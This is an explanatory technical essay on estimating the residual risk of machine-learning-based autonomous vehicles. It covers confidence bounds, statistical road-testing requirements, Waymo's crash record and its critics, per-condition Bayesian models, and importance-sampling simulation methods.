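# Estimating the residual risk of learning-based autonomous systems from mixed and incomplete evidence

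## What residual risk means and what evidence is available

Residual risk is the probability and severity of harm that remain once all safety measures are in place. Engineers have long estimated it for reactors, aircraft and railway signalling. They now need to estimate it for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning, such as driverless cars, delivery drones and mobile robots, because no design removes all risk and somebody must decide whether a system may go into service. The estimate is hard to make because engineers cannot work out from a specification when a component trained on examples, such as a car's pedestrian detector, will fail, and the worst failures are too rare to count easily. Assessors have to work from mathematical proofs about some of the software, road tests, simulation and expert opinion.

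### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define the basic terms in Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which is for people who write safety standards. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", where harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Residual risk is "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented".

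The probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For example, a moving bus is a hazard, and people are exposed to it when they cross its path. The hazardous event is a failure to brake, and a pedestrian may still avoid harm by jumping clear. The failure probability of the braking software is therefore only one factor in the risk. The same software poses a larger risk on a faster bus or on a street where more people cross.

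A system with low residual risk can still be dangerous. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. They advise against the adjective "safe" where it adds nothing, because readers may take it as a guarantee. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

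### A shuttle with a learned detector

One example is a driverless shuttle bus that carries passengers along a fixed route. A neural network detects people and obstacles in camera images, and the shuttle brakes when the network detects one in the shuttle's path. This detector is a learned component, meaning that its developers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. A separate, much simpler safety monitor compares the measured distance to the nearest object with the distance the shuttle needs to stop, and applies the brakes itself if the margin runs out. The monitor's logic is short enough that engineers have proved it correct. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in a full driving system, where a monitoring channel can approve what the main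 channel proposes, reject it, or switch to a fallback.

A demand is one occasion when a system must act. For the shuttle, it is an encounter in which the shuttle must brake to avoid a collision, and the system fails on that demand if neither the detector nor the monitor stops the shuttle in time. A camera produces many images during one encounter, so counting each image as a separate demand would fill the record with near-copies of the same event. Salako and Muhammad count each decision of the monitor, but concede that successive decisions may be coupled, so statistical independence holds only approximately. Needless braking is a different type of failure, which can throw a standing passenger to the floor.

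Any failure probability also refers to particular conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the operational design domain of an automated driving system (ADS) as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function". The manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries, using conditions such as rain, fog, light, road type and area, and the vehicle must detect when it reaches a boundary and bring itself to a safe stop. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Two routes in the same domain may have quite different profiles, for example if one runs past a school and the other through a business park. If the detector tends to miss small children, its failure probability per demand is higher on the school route, even though the software is the same.

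### Failures per demand, per hour and per mile

A failure probability per demand suits equipment that acts only when called on, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. For equipment that works continuously, engineers prefer a failure rate per hour. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) cites a requirement of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour for certain flight-critical aircraft electronics. Road safety statistics are often given per mile or per kilometre.

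Converting a failure rate per demand into a rate per hour or per mile requires knowing how often demands occur. Suppose a vehicle fails on one demand in 10,000, meets a demand every ten hours and averages 10 miles per hour. It then fails once in 100,000 hours, or once in a million miles. On a quieter road with half as many demands, the failure rate per mile halves, although the vehicle is no better at braking. Comparing two vehicles by failures per mile is therefore fair only if they meet similar traffic.

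### The claim and the confidence in it

A statement such as "this system fails on at most one demand in 10,000" gives a limit on the failure probability but doesn't give the confidence in that limit. Failure probability and confidence are separate numbers because they express different kinds of uncertainty. Failure probability expresses aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance events in the world. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances these are or when they will occur. The failure probability per demand expresses how often they do. Confidence expresses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, in this case of the true failure probability. It is the probability, given the evidence, that a claim about that true value is correct. More testing can raise confidence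 without changing the system's reliability.

The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s depended on this distinction. The original requirement for its software-based protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. As Bishop and colleagues recount, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software had a simpler hardware backup that could support a stronger reliability claim, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. It never became clear how confident the assessors were in that figure, or how confident they needed to be. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that reasonable confidence in one in 10,000 justified treating one in 1,000 as true.

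Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out when that inference holds. Let P be the unknown failure probability per demand. The assessor commits to a single statement, that P is at most y, and admits a doubt x that it is larger. The chance of failure on the next demand is then the average of the possible values of P, each weighted by how probable the assessor thinks it. Since the assessor has not said how these beliefs are spread, a cautious analyst takes the spread that makes the average as large as possible. All the belief in values up to y, which amounts to 1 − x, goes to y itself. All the doubt x goes to P = 1, a system that fails every time. The average is

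(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

With 99% confidence in one failure in 10,000, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, so the bound is 0.010099, or about one in 100, which is a hundred times worse than the claim. A stronger claim would not help, because with the same 1% doubt, even a claim of one in a billion gives a bound of about one in 100. Doubt and claimed probability enter the formula symmetrically, so the larger one, usually the doubt in practice, largely determines the bound. An assessor who claims one in 10,000 to guarantee one in 1,000, as at Sizewell, needs 99.91% confidence. Guaranteeing one in 100,000 requires more than 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues think it unlikely that real experts would claim that much confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

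Putting all the doubt on a system that always fails is pessimistic, because a shuttle that has braked correctly even once does not fail every time. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative for practical use until a record of failure-free operation supplements it. Capping the possible error also lowers the bound. If the assessor in the example is sure that the true probability is at most 100 times the claimed one, the bound falls from one in 100 to about one in 5,000. But the cap needs its own justification, and Bloomfield and colleagues regard such assumptions as harder to defend.

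Doubt also raises the average failure probability under milder assumptions. The same paper models an assessor's beliefs with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail towards high values. If the most likely failure probability is 0.003 and the assessor is about 67% sure that the true value is below 0.01, the average is roughly 0.01, more than three times the most likely value.

The combined figure holds for one demand but can mislead badly over many, because the same unknown P applies to every demand. If a detector is bad, it is bad on every trip. If an analyst treats 0.010099 as an independent chance of failure on each of 1,000 demands, the probability of completing all of them without failure appears to be about 0.004%. The worst-case beliefs behind 0.010099 actually give about 90%, because they include a 99% chance that the system is as good as claimed, and such a system has about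 a 90% chance of completing 1,000 demands without failure. Bishop and colleagues warn against this shortcut and add that beliefs that are cautious for one measure of reliability may not be cautious for another.

### Four kinds of evidence

Engineers set out how evidence supports a claim in an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, adopt a common definition, under which a safety case uses evidence to argue step by step that a system is safe for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe the purpose of an assurance case as "justifiable confidence in the truth of a claim". The shuttle's operator would claim that the probability of failing to brake on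 a demand is acceptably small on this route and within the operational design domain. Evidence about the shuttle comes from formal proof, from tests and operating records, from simulation and from expert judgement.

The proof shows that the monitor's logic commands braking when the margin runs out, for every combination of measured speed and distance. Testing could not establish this because it can't cover every combination. But the proof does not show that the measurements are accurate or that the brakes work well, so a range sensor could still miss a thin pole, or the brakes could grip poorly on wet leaves. The proof also doesn't cover the learned detector, because proving the detector correct would require a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can write.

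Road tests exercise the whole vehicle, including its real sensors and brakes, and produce a failure count from which an assessor can calculate a bound on the failure probability. The bound applies to the software version and operational profile tested, and demonstrating a very small failure probability usually takes more miles than a test programme can drive. Counting failures also requires some interpretation. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad point out that analysts must reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had not braked, and that this reconstruction depends on a model.

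Engineers can use simulation to test thousands of encounters that are too rare or too dangerous to stage on a street, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. But the failures they count occur on artificial images, among road users who move according to a programmer's assumptions. Simulation alone cannot show how well these failures match failures on the road.

Experts therefore have to judge whether the test route resembles next year's traffic, whether the proof's assumptions hold on this vehicle, and how much weight to give a careful development process. They can assess any part of the claim, even parts with no data. But they are least reliable where the claim is most demanding because, as Bishop and colleagues note, people are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of probability distributions.

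### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Hawkins and colleagues rely on others to define "sufficiently safe". They observe that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from its human-operated equivalent, so comparing the two directly may not settle what counts as safe enough. The main industry standards also leave the acceptable level of risk largely to the developer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but still misses a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to components that use artificial intelligence. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, provides a structure for scrutinising the evidence in a safety case. Manufacturers follow all three voluntarily unless a law or contract binds them.

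European Union law defines unreasonable risk as a level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria for residual risk, and a footnote gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 300 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that no unreasonable risk results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change these criteria.

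Two parallel United Nations instruments require manufacturers to show, through a safety case instead of fixed test procedures, that an automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One is a Global Technical Regulation, and the other is a UN Regulation under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. This benchmark is presumably stricter than average traffic, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, but how to quantify it remains open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the official guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, with no single approach presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same rule with different estimates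 of residual risk.

The UN forum adopted the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*), and UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, is taking longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026.

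Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark, and leaves the detail to a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK responded to the government's consultation. The draft includes principles on obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft as a foundation, but argues that the principles need clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

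## Statistical testing and operating records

The simplest statistical evidence about the shuttle is a run of demands on which it never failed. If its failure probability per demand is p, it gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor system can also produce a clean run by luck. Testers therefore choose how much luck to allow for, usually 5%, and work out how large p could be before a clean run became that unlikely:

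(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands with 95% confidence, the shuttle needs about 30,000 demands in a row without a failure, or 3/p, where p is the claimed maximum probability of failure per demand. At one demand every ten hours, that is 300,000 hours, or 34 years of non-stop driving by one vehicle. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 4.6/p demands, only about half as many again, but a claim ten times stronger takes ten times as many. Testing can continue after a failure, but the total number of demands needed for 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/p after one failure and about 6.3/p after two.

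The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above p, a failure-free run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time. This differs from a 95% probability that the claim is true, which requires a prior, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. If the prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the numbers of failure-free trials needed for the two differ by at most one. Few engineers would accept that prior for a braking system, since it implies a 50% chance that the brakes fail more than half the time.

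The formula also assumes that p stays constant, that the demands are independent, and that the testers notice every failure. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate as a workable approximation in many cases, but note that developers normally keep changing a vehicle's learned components during testing.

### The mileage needed for road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the formula to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and 3/p is about 275 million miles. The cars would have to cover that distance without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about twelve and a half years.

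Even this would only show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count. At that rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries to show that the cars are safe before they go on sale.

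Aviation researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli had reached similar conclusions in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, that would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one system. They also examined two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults, still need far too much testing at this level. Running several separately written programs in parallel makes a joint failure very unlikely only if the programs fail independently, and no feasible test can establish that.

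Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a Bayesian version of the argument. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of a further s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor can be more confident than that only by starting with strong prior beliefs, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as experience with similar products, could justify beliefs strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

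One road death per 92 million miles, at 30 miles per hour, is about one per three million hours, or some 300 times the aviation limit. A large fleet can drive enough miles to test for that rate, but only on public roads after its release. At the same speed, testing for the European Union's stricter indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take about 900 million miles without a death.

### Waymo's record on injuries and deaths

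Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in American cities, now has a record on this scale. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the benchmark rate. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% below the benchmark, at about 3 compared with an expected 58.

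The crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require of every operator. The benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas and covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction only to about 74%.

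Chance cannot explain a gap this large, because with about 180 crashes, the statistical uncertainty in Waymo's own rate is roughly 15% either way. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and also finds a lower crash rate, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. It finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police. The researchers identified those crashes case by case and judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes, across all companies, would qualify. Results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

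There is much less evidence on deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. That mileage is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, so if there were no deaths, we could be almost 95% confident that Waymo is no worse than the national rate. A single death would raise the mileage needed for 95% confidence to about 435 million. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for the streets Waymo drives on, because it includes freeways and rural roads. Showing that deaths have fallen by 82%, as injuries have, would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death.

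Waymo's cars seem likely to have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo points out that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and it cites simulated reconstructions of past fatal crashes. But we cannot reliably infer deaths from injuries, because the ratio between them among human drivers may not hold for software that makes different mistakes, and three serious crashes are too few to estimate a new ratio. Waymo itself combines deaths with serious injuries partly because a technology that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would look safe if only injuries were counted.

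### Objections to the comparison

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that such figures establish that robotaxis are safer than people. One objection is that the software keeps changing, so the 271 million miles were driven by many versions. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that each new release must pass a separate safety review. This is a fair answer for judging the service's effect so far, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to approve the next release. If a new version has driven 10 million miles without a death, those miles alone only put an upper limit of 30 per 100 million miles on its death rate, and counting older miles requires an argument that the change did not make the software less safe.

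Koopman also warns that past performance may not carry over to new cities. Waymo operated in 15 cities by November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), but its published comparison with human drivers covers five areas, none with much snow. Within those five, Waymo's injury rate was fairly steady, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varied much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This gives some reason to expect a similar crash rate in a similar city. The percentage reduction, which was 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, is a worse guide because it depends heavily on how often human drivers crash in each city.

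Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of such cases and argues that the industry needs to take its effectiveness more seriously. Waymo responds that remote help has always been part of the design and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. Waymo's crash rate is therefore evidence about the cars and the staff together. It is weak evidence of what would happen if the staff were overwhelmed, for instance by a power cut that stranded many cars at once. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stopped at intersections during an outage.

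The choice of human baseline is harder to settle. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that a fair comparison must control for differences in location, weather, traffic and drivers. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. So the benchmark doesn't compare Waymo with the competent and careful driver in the British and United Nations rules.

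Waymo has better data on two related points. An insurance study over 25 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for its cars than for human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than for recent models, which are a closer comparison because Waymo's cars are newer than average. Its cars also travel empty between rides, when nobody inside can be injured, but crashes with an airbag deployment, which can happen whether or not anyone is aboard, also fell by 82%.

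The comparison also leaves out crashes that Waymo's cars cause without making contact, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist. Police data leave out vehicles that made no contact too, so the rule is the same for both sides, but it favours whichever side stops unexpectedly more often.

I do not think these objections overturn the result for injuries on surface streets, since the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference. They are stronger objections to claims about deaths, the next software release and roads the record does not cover.

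### Rare conditions hidden in an average

Waymo leaves freeways, one such type of road, out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones around Phoenix six times in April 2026, and that on 18 May seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall report, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

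The problem came back after freeway service resumed. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway service elsewhere too. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can resume freeway service in California.

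Waymo says that the construction-zone entries on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its injury statistics even if those had included freeways. Even if there had been injuries, an average could have hidden the problem. For example, if one mile in 10,000 passed an active closure, and injury crashes were 100 times as frequent on those miles as elsewhere, the average rate would rise by only about 1%, far less than the 15% uncertainty in Waymo's figure. The construction workers beside those miles would still face the full increase. The entries also came in clusters, including seven on one day. These can't be counted as independent trials, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure.

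A larger fleet meets more of these conditions. Koopman argues in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that after a tenfold increase in fleet size, one-off situations become continual incidents. More people are then in danger, even if the incident rate per mile is no higher.

### A failure rate for each operating condition

Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes a model that keeps such conditions separate. Popov, of City St George's, University of London, divides the operational design domain into operating conditions, such as dry daylight or heavy rain. Each condition i has its own accident probability per mile, pᵢ, and accounts for a share wᵢ of the miles. The overall accident probability per mile is the weighted sum

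p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

The shares make up the operational profile. Neither the shares nor the accident probabilities are known exactly, so Popov assigns priors to both and updates them as the miles accumulate.

Popov illustrates this with five unnamed conditions and deliberately high accident rates. Each prior works like an imaginary earlier record. For condition 1, it is equivalent to 2 accidents in 301 miles, and for condition 3 to 2 accidents in 1,502 miles, so the assessor knows much less about condition 1. The prior for the profile is equivalent to 100 miles, of which only 10 were in condition 1. A car then drives 100 miles without an accident, but 45 of them are in condition 1. Adding the new miles to the imaginary ones gives these averages:

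| Condition | Miles driven | Share of miles, before | Share of miles, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 10% | 27.5% | 6.645 | 5.780 |
| 2 | 30 | 10% | 20% | 2.494 | 2.404 |
| 3 | 7 | 40% | 23.5% | 1.332 | 1.325 |
| 4 | 9 | 30% | 19.5% | 1.996 | 1.978 |
| 5 | 9 | 10% | 9.5% | 2.494 | 2.439 |
| All | 100 | 100% | 100% | 2.29 | 3.00 |

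The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, as it should after a clean record. But the overall estimate rises by 31%, because the car spends far more time than expected in the condition where the estimated rate is highest and the evidence is weakest. If the same 100 miles had followed the expected profile, the overall estimate would have fallen slightly, to 2.23. A model with a single accident rate for all conditions would also have given a lower estimate, because it doesn't account for the change in the mix of miles.

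The figure is higher because it corrects an assumption about where the car drives, not because the car has become more dangerous. Part of it reflects ignorance about condition 1, which further testing can reduce. After 1,000 accident-free test miles in condition 1, the estimated rate there would drop to about 1.5 per 1,000 miles. The overall estimate would drop to about 1.8, provided the assessor did not count the test miles as normal use. The same 1,000 miles in condition 3 would barely change the overall estimate.

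The model in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) also estimates a car's risk by combining accident rates from the whole fleet with that car's own operational profile. In the paper's example, adding four cars that each drive 100 miles without an accident brings the fleet's total to 500 miles and lowers the first car's estimate from 3.00 to 2.57 accidents per 1,000 miles. The fleet average is 2.45, so using it for this car would understate the risk. An operator could also combine the fleet's accident rates with the expected operational profile of a new city or of a shuttle route past a school.

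These advantages require more data. If Waymo divided its 271 million miles equally among ten conditions, then even with no deaths it could conclude only that the death rate in each was below about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the national average. With so few miles per condition, the result depends heavily on the priors, which somebody has to justify. Somebody also has to choose the conditions, and Popov concedes that describing even one operational design domain is difficult. If nobody lists construction closures as a separate condition, the model will average them in with the rest of the freeway.

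## Simulation results and how far they transfer to the real world

Developers can simulate encounters far faster than a test fleet meets them, which helps when road miles are scarce, but the probability of a rare failure is still hard to estimate. The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo sampling, draws encounters at random with the frequencies they have in real traffic and divides the number of failures by the number of simulations. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. Estimating a failure probability to within 30% either way with 90% confidence takes about 30 failures. If the shuttle fails once in a million encounters, that takes about 30 million simulations, which may all have to be repeated for a new software version. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names this problem in its title.

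### Importance sampling

Importance sampling produces dangerous encounters more often than real traffic does and then corrects for it. Let P(x) be the probability of encounter x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation, and let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in that encounter and 0 if it doesn't. After n simulated encounters drawn from q, the estimated failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

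Each failure has weight P/q. If the simulator produces an encounter 1,000 times as often as it happens in the real world, a failure in that encounter counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q is above zero wherever the system can fail.

Suppose that a child runs into the shuttle's path in one encounter in 10,000, and that the shuttle fails in 1% of these encounters and in no others. Its failure probability is one in a million per encounter. An engineer makes half of the simulated encounters run-outs, so each run-out has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Among 6,000 simulations there will be about 3,000 run-outs and 30 failures, and the estimate is 30 × 0.0002/6,000, which is one in a million. Plain sampling needs 30 million simulations for similar precision.

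The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the shuttle also fails half the time when low sun reflects off a wet road, which happens in one encounter in 100,000. The true failure probability is then six in a million. If the engineer's simulation produces glare ten times less often than real traffic does, 6,000 simulations have only a 0.6% chance of including it. The estimate will almost always be close to one in a million, six times too low, and nothing in the results will look wrong. If a glare failure does occur, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about one in 600, nearly 300 times too high.

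*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) analyses this danger mathematically. The simulation has to cover the most probable point in every separate region of failures, and missing one can cause a systematic underestimate that nobody detects. A common safeguard is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the simulations from ordinary traffic. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) relies on such a limit to obtain finite-sample guarantees. However, adding ordinary traffic does not reveal the glare. Without some assumption about where failures lie, only the 600 or so ordinary encounters among the 6,000 are evidence about failures that nobody thought of. If none of those 600 encounters ends in failure, they support a bound of only one in 200.

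*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes subset simulation, which needs less advance knowledge. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, such as coming within five metres of a pedestrian, then within two metres, and then hitting the pedestrian. The probability of each step, given the one before, is estimated and the results are multiplied, so six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. This works well when near misses lead up to a failure, but it is less useful when a detector fails to detect somebody, because there may be no near misses to follow.

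### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Traffic involves too many variables for an engineer to choose q by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose it. The network controls the simulated vehicles around the car under test. Most drive normally, but occasionally one makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as a badly timed lane change, with a probability the network has learned. Very few moments of driving affect whether a crash happens, so training the network is also a rare-event problem. The researchers therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data. In one experiment, these made up 99.3% of all time steps.

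In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about 1.6 times in ten million runs in ordinary traffic and about 3.2 times in a thousand runs in the traffic trained to be hostile, and the weights corrected for this difference. Estimating the crash rate to the chosen precision took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in hostile traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all the experiments, the speed-up ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times.

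One version of the training that Feng and colleagues tried produced traffic that led to an underestimate of the crash rate. They could see this because they had also run more than 200 million simulations in ordinary traffic. A developer who adopts the method to avoid those runs would not have that check. Their estimate is "unbiased" only in the sense that it agrees on average with their simulation of ordinary traffic. They built that traffic from recorded driving and assume that it represents real roads, which the speed-up does not test. They did put a real car on two test tracks, but the traffic around it was still virtual.

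Importance sampling has since become part of a proposed test by independent assessors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) sets out the method, which estimates a crash rate and also looks for failures that no predefined scenario covers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. At that rate, plain sampling would produce about 30 crashes in 10,000 simulated miles, so importance sampling is hardly necessary. It becomes valuable for a car that crashes about as rarely as people do, because plain sampling would then need about ten million miles to produce as many crashes.

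Related methods now also work on commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two guided searches found failures in a self-driving truck system where plain Monte Carlo testing found none. It groups the failures by their common patterns, which helps engineers decide what to fix. Grouping matters for counting too, because a search that has found one weakness tends to return many variations of it. However, engineers can estimate a failure rate from a list of failures only if each failure has a valid weight.

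### Whether the scenarios match actual use

A simulation can misestimate either factor in Popov's weighted sum, the failure probability in a condition or that condition's share of actual use. The simulated shuttle may brake better on wet leaves than the real one, which makes the estimated failure probability wrong. Even if the simulator is accurate, the test suite may include far fewer wet leaves than the route does. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies both problems in existing simulations of dangerous traffic, where road users behave and move unrealistically and the mix of situations is also unrealistic.

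The mix of scenarios is easier to check. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, compare the mix in a test suite with the operational profile. They divide driving into categories, such as a city street at night in bad weather. The suite's share of scenarios in category k, written πₖ, is a simple count. The share in actual use, θₖ, is uncertain because operating records are limited, so the method combines them with a prior. If the prior expects a share yₖ and counts as much as n₀ observations, and cₖ of n recorded situations fall into the category, the estimated share is

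θₖ = (n₀yₖ + cₖ) / (n₀ + n).

The distance between the suite and actual use is then

D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|.

The distance between the mix of conditions in the suite and the mix in use runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. A distance of 0.05 means that every group of conditions has a share in the suite within five percentage points of its share in use. Assessors can rarely justify an exact value of n₀, so the method uses a range of values and gives a range of distances. If the range of distances is wide, the assessor needs more operating data.

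The paper's example has 32 categories, made from two levels each of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. Its 1,600 synthetic scenarios deliberately over-sample the harder conditions. The distance is still only 0.0011 to 0.0045, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues interpret as highly representative. But the operating records in the example appear to be the suite's own counts, so a tiny distance was almost guaranteed. The published over-sampling factors put the suite about 0.1 from the baseline profile that the prior assumes, more than 20 times the largest reported distance. The example shows how the calculation works but is not evidence about any real suite. The same problem could arise in practice because, as the researchers acknowledge, suites and operating records often come from the same limited data.

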